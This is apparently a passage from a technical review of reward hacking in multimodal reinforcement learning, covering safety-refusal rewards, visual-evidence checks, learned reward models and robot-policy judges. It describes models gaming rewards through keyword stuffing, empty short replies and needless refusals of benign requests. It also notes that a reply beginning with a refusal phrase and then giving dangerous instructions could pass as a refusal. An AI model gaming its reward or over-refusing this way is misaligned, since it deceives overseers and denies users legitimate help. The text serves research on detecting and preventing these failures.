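A reward for sensitivity to the image can favour a confident misreading because it doesn't check whether the model interpreted the image correctly. A designer can instead reward the model for describing what is in the image, and check the description. For a photograph of a kitchen, a reply would get a higher reward for mentioning a knife on the counter if there is one. But this method works only as well as the check, and training will favour any wording that passes.

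*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a crude check of stated visual evidence led to more failures than no visual check.

### Three rewards for one safety task

In their main task, the model receives an image and a request, and should help with harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. The questions come from four public safety benchmarks. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled each question benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference reply. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on example replies, then applied GRPO with 649 benign and risky questions. They tested the trained models on 320 others.

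The "outcome-only" reward depends on whether the reply contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". On a risky question, a refusal scores +3 and any other reply scores −3. On a benign question, a refusal scores −1.5 and any other reply scores +1.5. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, penalise repetition and add 0.1 for replies of more than five words.

The "answer-aware" reward gives less weight to refusal and adds credit for using the reference reply's words. A reply that contains a share $c$ of those words earns $3\sqrt{c}$.

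The "evidence-aware" reward adds a visual check to the answer-aware one. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B listed what was visible in each image, with an average of 19 entries. If a reply mentions a share $s$ of the list, and a share $u$ of its content words appear in neither the list nor the reference, the extra score is

$$0.75\sqrt{s} - 1.6\,u$$

For refusals of risky requests, both terms shrink to 30% of their usual size.

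A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the judge for evaluation. It saw the image, the question, the risk label and the reference reply, and decided whether each response was "hacking", which covered irrelevant answers, needless refusals and short templates. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
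| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

At every model size, adding the reference's words helped and adding the visual check made things worse. The second effect is much smaller, at seven to eleven of the 320 responses. The 95% margin on each difference is five to seven points if the two sets of responses are treated as separate samples. Four results in the same direction are suggestive, but they aren't independent because all four models answered the same questions.

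### How the outcome-only reward does its damage

The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10 alongside the same model's response from before reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 0.98 points on average, and its score fell steadily while the reward rose. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.64 points, and 54.9% of its responses were worse than before.

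Under the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at every size, from 0.01 to 0.48 points. Between 26.4% and 41.7% of responses still scored lower, which Yao and colleagues interpret as harm hidden by the average. Some of these lower scores may be noise, because two equally good replies can easily get slightly different marks, although noise alone would be a poor explanation if more than half of responses scored lower.

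The researchers blame the outcome-only reward's failures on its asymmetry. Refusing a risky question earns 6 points more than answering it, while answering a benign one earns only 3 points more than refusing it, so a model that is unsure which kind it has been given should refuse. But with GRPO, the size of these gaps should hardly matter, because all the rollouts in a group respond to the same question and normalising within the group cancels the difference in scale.

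The length penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose someone photographs the contents of a fridge and asks what to cook. A helpful 80-word reply scores 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.8. The reply "There are many good options here" scores 1.5 − 0.06 + 0.1 = 1.54. If one rollout in five is the empty sentence and the rest are the helpful reply, the empty sentence gets an advantage of 2 and the helpful replies get −0.5. The answer-aware reward reverses this order. If the long reply contains half of the reference's words and the short one contains 4%, the long reply scores about 1.92 and the short one about 1.14.

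This would also explain why the judge flagged only 18.3% of the largest model's responses as hacking when many more got worse. At least 36.6% got worse without being flagged, as we would expect if replies had become less detailed without turning into refusals. Comparing reply lengths before and after training would test this.

The phrase list is another weakness. A reply that began "I'm sorry" and then gave dangerous instructions would count as a refusal and earn the full 3 points.

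### Did training create the failures?

A model may have had these faults before reinforcement learning. To separate old failures from new ones, Yao and colleagues introduce the newly rewarded failure rate. They take the test questions on which the training reward scores the new response above the old one, and calculate how often the judge flags the new response:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\bigl(\text{new response flagged} \mid r_{\text{new}} > r_{\text{old}}\bigr)$$

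At both 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate under the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, though the gap was smaller with the answer-aware reward. The rewards had therefore risen disproportionately on responses that the judge rejected, so a reward curve that looks healthy may be misleading.

The newly rewarded failure rate can't establish the researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning actively created failures, because it ignores whether the old responses were any good. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 questions, and training only shortens those 40 bad replies, raising the reward on those questions alone. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 100%, against an overall failure rate of 40%, although the model has no new failures. A direct measure would count the questions on which the judge accepted the old response and rejected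 the new one.

The paired scores are better evidence of new harm, and they show it for the outcome-only reward. But they are also flawed, because the judge's instructions identified which response came from the trained model.

In a smaller experiment on charts, the problem was milder. When only format was rewarded, the reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, and the judge's quality score fell.

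### Ambiguous questions and an extreme reward

Hacking rates rose when the researchers added ambiguous questions to both training and testing. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward. The rate with the answer-aware reward also rose for the three larger models, by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points.

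Ambiguous questions made up 36% of the enlarged test. If the rate on the other questions stayed the same, the smallest model failed on about 58%, 40% and 53% of the ambiguous ones under the three rewards.

A bad incentive can't fully explain why the rate rose, although Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward and not to the difficulty of the questions. The outcome-only reward gives 2 for refusing an ambiguous request and only 0.5 for helping, even though the reference replies help and add a safety note. But the answer-aware reward gives more for helping than for refusing, and the rate rose by almost as much with it. Some of these questions are probably just harder to answer or to judge.

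Another experiment used a deliberately bad reward to compare training algorithms. Whatever the question, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also deducted points for long replies. GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across three model sizes. The rate for RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

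Rescaling rewards may be why GRPO did better than RLOO. If one rollout in eight produces the refusal sentence and the others earn −1, that rollout's advantage is 6 under standard RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward at the smallest size. An algorithm that learns slowly will look robust when the reward is bad, but might look weak when the reward is good. It would be fairer to compare the algorithms at equal reward, or at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The results don't justify recommending GRPO in general as the safest choice when a reward is unreliable.

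### Was the keyword check to blame?

The evidence-aware formula invites keyword stuffing. Suppose a reply has ten content words, none of which are on the list of 19 words for visible things, and four of which are also missing from the reference. Adding five listed words, such as "sink" and "towel", raises the reward by 0.38 for mentioning them. It also lowers the share of unsupported words from 4/10 to 4/15, which reduces that penalty by 0.21. The extra length lowers the reward by 0.05, so the net gain is 0.55, even though the reply is no more useful.

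The penalty for unsupported words could also do harm. If the list has "car" and the reply says "vehicle", a correct word counts as a hallucination. Yao and colleagues attribute the higher failure rates to superficial mentions of objects, which is likely but unproven. Training with each term alone would show which one raised the failure rates.

From this and a second result, they conclude that a verifier's reliability matters more than how much information the reward contains. For the second result, they used chart questions and replaced the two keyword terms with a model's judgement. The model was given the image and rated each response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded, worth 1, 0.25 or −1 points after weighting. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5% with the model's judgement.

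The task, the verifier, and the size and form of the visual reward all changed between the two experiments, although they are described as the same intervention with a different verifier. Keyword checks might work better on charts, where the relevant evidence is often a number or a label, and a model judge might fail on the safety questions, but nobody tested either combination.

The 1.5-point improvement is weak evidence. The paper describes the safety data in detail but doesn't give the size of the chart test. Distinguishing 10.0% from 8.5% with 95% confidence would take nearly 3,000 responses in each group if the groups were separate samples. The paper also lists validation on charts among its limitations, as "ongoing work".

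A larger problem is that the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied the grounding reward during training and judged hacking at evaluation. One appendix says it was never used in training, but the main text and the description of the chart reward both say it was. If the judge misreads the height of a bar, training rewards the misreading and the evaluation may then accept it. The two roles had separate instructions, and only the evaluation included a reference answer, so it would probably still catch wrong final answers. A reference answer helps much less when the final answer is correct but the visual evidence is invented, which is the failure this reward was meant to prevent. The chart result could therefore reflect better grounding, or just responses that suit this judge.

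### Changing only the judge

Another experiment provides better evidence that reliability matters. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for including visual facts that help solve a geometry problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved problems from Geometry3K, and the researchers kept the 1,442 correct solutions. A text model extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10", and a manual check found 96% of them accurate. During training, a text-only judge compares each response with the facts for that problem, and the visual reward is the share of those facts that the response reflects. The model also receives the usual rewards for accuracy and format.

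Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with judges of different sizes, keeping the facts, the problems and the reward's weight the same. Results became steadily worse as the judge got smaller. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the model scored lower than it had before training on MathVerse (46.1 against 47.4) and MathVision (24.2 against 25.1). A judge that approved everything would give every rollout the same visual reward, leaving the accuracy reward to guide training. Because the model ended up below its starting point, the weak judge probably pushed training in a harmful direction.

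With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the visual reward helped, but not by itself. It made responses repetitive, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases. These are averages of their scores on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 50.6 |
| GRPO with the repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| GRPO with the visual reward | 51.6 |
| GRPO with both | 53.0 |
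| Both, but a multimodal judge without a list of facts | 51.0 |

The visual reward and the repetition penalty each added about a point on its own. In the last row, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language judge did worse than a text-only judge with a list of facts, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. This result goes against Yao and colleagues' advice to use a judge that can see the image. A reliable verifier evidently needs something definite to check against, as the reference captions also suggested for caption rewards.

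The visual reward has the same gap as a caption reward that checks only completeness. It rewards the model for stating facts on the list but doesn't penalise it for describing a triangle that isn't there.

Some direct evidence of better perception comes from 50 problems that the researchers inspected by hand. Accuracy-only training changed the verdict on perception in six cases compared with the untrained model, four one way and two the other. Training with the visual reward changed it in twelve, split ten to two, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04). All six changes under accuracy-only training would have had to go the same way to reach significance, so that result is too small to support the paper's claim that such training fails to improve perception.

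### Boxes and points

A model can guess from the question that a photograph of a street contains a car, but it is much harder to guess where the car is. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes coordinates into its reasoning whenever it mentions an important object. In one version the coordinates mark a box around the object, and in the other they mark a point on it.

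The researchers used an automatic segmentation system to outline about 72,000 objects in the training images. For boxes, the reward is the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes. For points, each object gets an F1 score, which rewards points on the right objects and penalises surplus or missing ones. Both rewards are averaged over the reference objects, and a small vision-language model matches the trained model's descriptions to these objects.

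They trained Gemma3-4B on worked examples and then with GRPO, with and without the location reward. These are its accuracies on two counting tests and four tests of spatial relations:

| Test | Boxes, no location reward | Boxes, with reward | Points, no location reward | Points, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench | 37.2 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| CountQA | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| VSR | 66.8 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
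| EmbSpatial | 57.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial | 34.9 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

The reward improved all six scores for boxes, by an average of 1.6 points, but made almost no difference overall for point coordinates. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that the point reward is too coarse. If a car's box is 100 units wide and a predicted box of the same size is 10 units too far to the right, the box reward is 0.82. At 50 units off, it is 0.33. A point earns full credit anywhere on the car, so once every rollout's point lands on the car, they all get the same reward.

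Finer grading, which is one form of information density, seems to help here, but the comparison also changes what the model has to write. The version with points averaged 42.2 without the location reward, about the same as the version with boxes did with the reward (42.4). The box reward may have helped the model with a harder format without giving it better spatial skills than points alone would have.

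If several descriptions match the same object, only the first one counts, so the model can't gain credit by guessing repeatedly. Tags for objects outside the reference aren't penalised, up to a fixed number. This protects useful evidence that the reference missed, but it also lets a model point to an irrelevant or invented object without losing reward.

### Asking separate questions

Instead of searching a response for evidence, a designer can ask the model about the image directly. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PEARL, which attaches a checklist of short visual questions to each reasoning problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, with answers such as a number or a label that a rule can check. The model answers the checklist five times in a separate prompt. If every answer is wrong, PEARL skips the reasoning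 problem. Otherwise it multiplies the advantages for reasoning by

$$\min(\bar{R}_p,\ 0.5)$$

where $\bar{R}_p$ is the average share of checklist answers that were right. Correct checklist answers also earn a reward of their own.

Yao and colleagues recommend PEARL as a "hard gate" that avoids the exploits of keyword rewards, but the gate is very easy to pass. If the model answers four questions five times each, one right answer out of the twenty is enough. A model that got each question right only 10% of the time would pass 88% of the time. The multiplier is more selective, giving a problem with an average checklist score of 0.2 40% of the weight of one with a score of 0.5 or more.

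Keyword stuffing wouldn't help a model with the checklist, because each question has one short answer. But PEARL doesn't check the evidence in the reasoning. All five rollouts on a problem get the same multiplier, so when two rollouts reach the right answer, one with a correctly measured angle gets no more reward than one with a guessed angle. A model could also answer the checklist correctly and then contradict those answers in its reasoning.

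On six tests of visual mathematics and logic, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 44.2 after GRPO and 47.9 after PEARL. Of that 3.7-point gain, 1.6 points came from adding the checklist reward to GRPO, 0.9 from filtering questions better and dropping the KL penalty, and 1.2 from the gate and multiplier. In another set of runs, setting the checklist reward's weight to zero gave an average of 44.8. If those runs kept the gate and multiplier, as the formula implies, these two did little without the reward. A small weight worked best, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average from 47.9 to 45.2.

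A longer checklist improved the model less than a short one. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had a model describe each image in detail, then write more, finer-grained questions from the description. The average score fell from 47.9 with the short list to 45.5 with the longer one, still above GRPO. The longer list checked facts that the problem didn't need, and it may also have contained more wrong answers because it relied on a generated description. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

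On Geometry3K problems, training on the checklists alone also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 40.1 to 42.4, compared with 43.0 for training on the problems themselves and 45.4 for PEARL. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5. PEARL still lowered two of the six scores, MathVision from 54.1 to 53.7 and DynaMath from 50.1 to 47.8.

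### Rewarding only the image encoder

PEARL uses checklist rewards to update the whole model. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, argue that this doesn't distinguish which module was responsible for an error. If the model reads a diagram correctly and then makes an arithmetic error, an accuracy reward penalises the image encoder along with the language model. Their method, MSPO, updates the encoder with only the checklist reward, and the projector and language model with only the accuracy reward.

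They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K with the rewards assigned in different ways. The averages cover seven benchmarks:

| Reward for the encoder | Reward for the projector and language model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 33.61 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 35.20 |
| None (frozen) | Accuracy | 35.87 |
| Both | Accuracy | 36.13 |
| Both | Both | 34.00 |
| Checklist | Accuracy | 37.21 |

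Sending both rewards to the whole model removed most of GRPO's benefit. The perception reward did harm even though a rule checked the answers, so an accurate verifier isn't enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that the checklist requires answers without explanation, and training the language model on many of these may weaken its reasoning.

A difference in weights may explain why this result seems to contradict PEARL, which improved when both rewards reached the language model. PEARL's best weight for the checklist was only 0.1. MSPO sets its weight to 0.9, then scales it down according to how often the model solves the main problem, so the effective weight is at most 0.45. MSPO chose this weighting for the version that updates only the encoder, and a much smaller weight might have made the shared version work too.

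How the reward is scaled also matters. Cho and colleagues give a positive reward when more than 70% of a checklist is right and a negative one otherwise. If they scaled the reward by the share of correct answers, a model with none of five questions right would get −0 and a model with three right would get −0.6, so the better attempt would receive the larger penalty. They scale by statistical confidence instead, which gives about −1.00 and −0.49. Using the share of correct answers lowered the average from 37.21 to 36.26.

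PEARL's checklist instructions allow questions about facts stated in the problem's text, which a model can answer without the image. MSPO averaged 36.04 with checklists that followed those instructions and 37.21 with stricter ones, limited to visible facts that the solution needs. Grounding in the image and relevance therefore seem to matter for checklist questions as well as for the main task, though the difference is just over one point on one small model.

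Perception-R1 fared worse in the same study, where its full method scored slightly below plain GRPO at both 3 billion parameters (34.77 against 35.20) and 7 billion (41.27 against 41.98), although it was trained on fewer problems (1,442 against 2,101). When Cho and colleagues used Perception-R1's coverage reward for the encoder alone, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.24.

As a test of whether perception had improved, the trained models answered 943 checklist questions about unseen diagrams, twelve times each. MSPO answered 62.6% correctly and PAPO 61.1%. That is a small lead for a model trained on this kind of question, and MSPO took about 26 minutes longer per training step than GRPO.

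## What happens when the reward is a learned judge?

A rule can check a short answer about an image, but it can't easily check whether an explanation of a photograph is clear and helpful. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to judge those qualities. It takes an image, a question and a response, and returns a score.

### From preferences to a score

The training data are preference pairs. People, or other AI models, see two responses to the same question about the same image and choose the better one. The reward model $r$ then usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

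$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a^+$ the chosen response and $a^-$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31.

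Training on ranked pairs depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A reward model therefore learns to use the image only from pairs whose ranking depends on the image. If one response is a clear sentence and the other is garbled, the model can rank them correctly without the image.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far a reward model could get that way. They trained judges from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, on three collections of preference pairs, and then removed the images from training, from testing or from both. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly when the training and test pairs came from the same collection:

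| Images in training | Images at test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The judges were almost as accurate without the images, even when they had been trained with them. Annotators chose the longer response in 68% of the RLHF-V pairs, so length was one possible clue, but the text-only judges lost only a little accuracy when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test pairs. POVID contains a subtler clue. Its rejected responses are correct answers with false details added, and these details often have nothing to do with the question. A judge can therefore score well by penalising irrelevant description, whether or not it is true.

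These habits worked poorly on other collections. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on pairs from the same collection to 68.1% on pairs from the other two. In the worst case, a judge trained on POVID ranked 47.8% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance.

To see whether text shortcuts caused the drop, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only judge ranked correctly and pairs that it didn't. The ordinary judge was, on average, 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only judge got right. Some of this gap would exist without any shortcut, because both judges tend to fail on pairs that are difficult or wrongly labelled. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the results in the table.

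### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Their remedy trains a text-only judge alongside the main one and uses it to weight each pair. With $L$ for the main judge's loss on a pair and $L_t$ for the text-only judge's loss, the weight is

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

Suppose the main judge gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.7 in each of two pairs, a loss of 0.36 per pair. If the text-only judge gives that choice 0.95 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second, the weights are 0.13 and 0.82, so the second pair counts more than six times as much. Developers can discard the text-only judge after training.

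This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell by 1.2 points. Smaller judges, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6 to 7 points on unfamiliar collections. A weakness of the method is that it also gives more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from the text because someone mislabelled them.

Li and colleagues also had each judge pick the best of 64 responses to each question from three benchmarks, and GPT-4o scored the chosen responses. The reweighted judges did better than the ordinary ones in all nine comparisons. One ordinary judge's choices scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a broad test, which was worse than the 43.4 for responses with no selection. Its reweighted version scored 44.5. But selecting from a fixed set of responses is a less demanding test of a judge than training, because a model in training can learn to produce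 whatever the judge overrates.

### What training does with a judge's mistakes

Every judge overrates some responses. A short derivation shows which of these mistakes training will amplify. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

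Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

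The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the judge scores those responses 0.8. Another 2% of responses are wrong in a way that the judge likes, and score 1.0. The other 68% are plainly wrong and score 0. The formula gives these percentages:

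| $\beta$ | Correct | Wrong but approved | Plainly wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 2.0 | 68.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 64.2 | 6.4 | 29.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 81.8 | 14.8 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 21.6 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 0.96 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the mean reward keeps rising, but the share of correct responses peaks near $\beta = 0.2$ and then collapses. At first, correct responses outnumber the approved errors 15 to 1. The errors score 0.2 higher, which divides that ratio by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, or about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 55 when it is 0.05. One rare mistake is therefore enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

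As $1/\beta$ increases, the logarithm of an outcome's share changes at a rate equal to that outcome's reward minus the current mean reward. Correct responses have a reward of 0.8, so their share rises until the mean reward reaches 0.8 and then falls.

By the same rule, a judge can amplify an error even when it scores that error lower than a correct response. If the approved errors in this example scored 0.7 instead of 1.0, their share would still double to about 4% before falling. It would rise at first because most other responses score much lower.

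Real training only approximates this formula. Training may stop far from the optimum, GRPO rescales the rewards, and a model can learn behaviour that it almost never showed at the start. The formula is most useful for predicting which outcomes will become more likely first.

### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction on robot arms. In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A learned judge called Robometer estimates the probability of success from eight video frames, and the simulator records which drawer actually moved.

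Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on the score from Robometer, a learned judge, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training on the score from a second judge, RoboReward-8B, caused much the same problem.

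A developer watching the success rate would have been pleased. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But about five sixths of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to reject. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher just 54% of the time.

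The formula explains why both outcomes became more common. Under the starting policy, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above the overall mean, so training moved the robot from doing little to opening a drawer, often the wrong one.

Robometer's fault is almost the reverse of the text-only shortcut. Its scores clearly depended on the images, but when the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher. The scores reflected whether a drawer had opened, but largely not which one the instruction named. A reward can therefore depend heavily on the image and still miss the detail that makes an answer correct.

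Luo and colleagues then predicted how training would turn out on another task before running it. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one, and the relevant comparison was between their scores. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and the researchers predicted that training would go wrong only there. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared from the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%.

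The check was right every time across nine studies, and seven of its predictions were made in advance. Applying it takes some skill, though, because someone has to know which mistakes to look for and which outcomes compete with them. For example, on the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes, so the comparison used for stacking would have missed the problem.

The researchers also found that they could fix the problem by editing the frames before Robometer scored them. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator and rendered the frames again. The wrong drawer now appeared where it had started, so the average score for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures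 by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record.

The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. In 120 trials for each reward, Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on the repaired reward. The repair requires a simulator in which the program can move objects back, so it doesn't carry over directly to questions about photographs.

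### When the reward rises and success never comes

The drawer policy did get better at its task, but *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learned nothing useful. The robot had to fit a nut onto a peg in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and a general vision-language model judged from video whether it had succeeded. Over five training runs, the reward from this judge rose, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often marked the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

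The exponential formula shows why early false approvals do so much damage. When the judge gives only 0 or 1, every approved attempt gets the same multiplier, and very strong optimisation leaves the starting policy's approved attempts in their original proportions. If the policy starts with a success rate of $p$, and the judge approves a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, the success rate among approved attempts is

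$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)f}$$

Gumbsch and colleagues studied a different task, placing a can, and found that the judge approved every successful attempt ($t = 100\%$) and about a quarter of failed ones ($f = 26.1\%$). If a policy succeeded 1% of the time with a judge like that, only 3.7% of the approved attempts would be successes. If the policy never succeeded at the start, every approved attempt would be a failure.

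Their remedy rewrites the judge's instructions without changing its weights. A second model proposes a more exact description of success, using a few human or scripted demonstrations, and the method keeps any rewrite that makes fewer mistakes on them. Correctly rejecting a failure counts 100 times as much as correctly accepting a success. On the can task, this reduced false approvals from 26.1% to zero, while the share of true successes it recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. By the formula above, this is an excellent trade, because missed successes slow learning but don't misdirect it.

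Success on the Meta-World tasks rose by up to 40%, and on one of them the robot did almost as well as with true rewards. But the zero offers limited reassurance, because it comes from the same three demonstrations that the method used to choose the wording. The only failures in those demonstrations are the unfinished early parts of good attempts, so they don't cover the many stranger things a robot will try during training.

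Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined such failures on a larger scale in *SOLE-R1*. Robots started from random behaviour and trained on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress from the video as their only reward. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with the Gemini models, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter judge that the researchers trained for this purpose.

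They compared the progress that each judge reported with what the robot had really achieved. GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed by reporting success that hadn't happened, whereas SOLE-R1 mostly failed by giving low or flat scores that taught the robot little. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of the judge's failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
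|---|---|---|---|
| Saw success that wasn't there | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on looks, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general models mistook a gripper hiding an object for one that had lifted it, and a gripper near an object for one that had grasped it. A robot can learn to create both views without doing the task. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 100 attempts are spread across all the judges and SOLE-R1's developers sorted them. The large difference in false successes is more believable because it matches the separate comparison of reported and true progress.

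SOLE-R1's training data help explain why it scores cautiously. The researchers included genuine failed attempts, which they made by inserting random actions into good demonstrations in a simulator. When they removed these and kept only artificial failures made by playing parts of videos backwards, robots exploited the judge much more often. Removing the written reasoning made the scores flatter and noisier but not much easier to exploit.

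### Does benchmark accuracy identify a safe judge?

Developers usually compare judges by how often they agree with human preferences on a fixed set of pairs. On one such benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0% and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.6% for a judge with only 7 billion parameters. The higher score alone does not show that the newer judge is safer to train against.

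In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train simple judges. Each judge is a learned weighted sum of the internal features of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version. The training pairs need no human preferences, because a program makes each rejected caption by editing a real one, for example by changing "red fence" to "blue fence".

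They trained two of these judges on different sets of edits. Edits in one set greatly changed how well the caption matched the image according to CLIP, an older image-text model, while edits in the other barely changed CLIP's score. On the Multimodal RewardBench categories that they used for comparison, the judges scored 59.7% and 60.3%, a practical tie. But judges with nearly the same headline score can reward quite different things. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, one judge scored 72.0% at spotting hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. The hallucination gap comes from 749 pairs and is probably real, while the reasoning gap comes from 317 and is less certain.

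A judge's overall score can also hide a bias towards shorter or longer responses. On the benchmark's safety and bias category, the judge built on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. This gap mostly reflects response length rather than safety, because one judge favoured shorter responses and the other longer ones. The category pulled the larger judge's overall score down to 65.9%, below the smaller judge's 70.8%, even though the larger judge did better on the categories where length mattered less.

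The researchers then trained a new judge on the captioning model's own mistakes. A program labelled 3,462 pairs of the model's outputs by looking for objects that weren't in the photograph or by checking answers. When the new judge picked among 16 captions, the share with an invented object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the model's most probable caption. The earlier judges brought no such improvement, yet they scored higher on VL-RewardBench, at 66.9% and 68.2% compared with the new judge's 61.5%.

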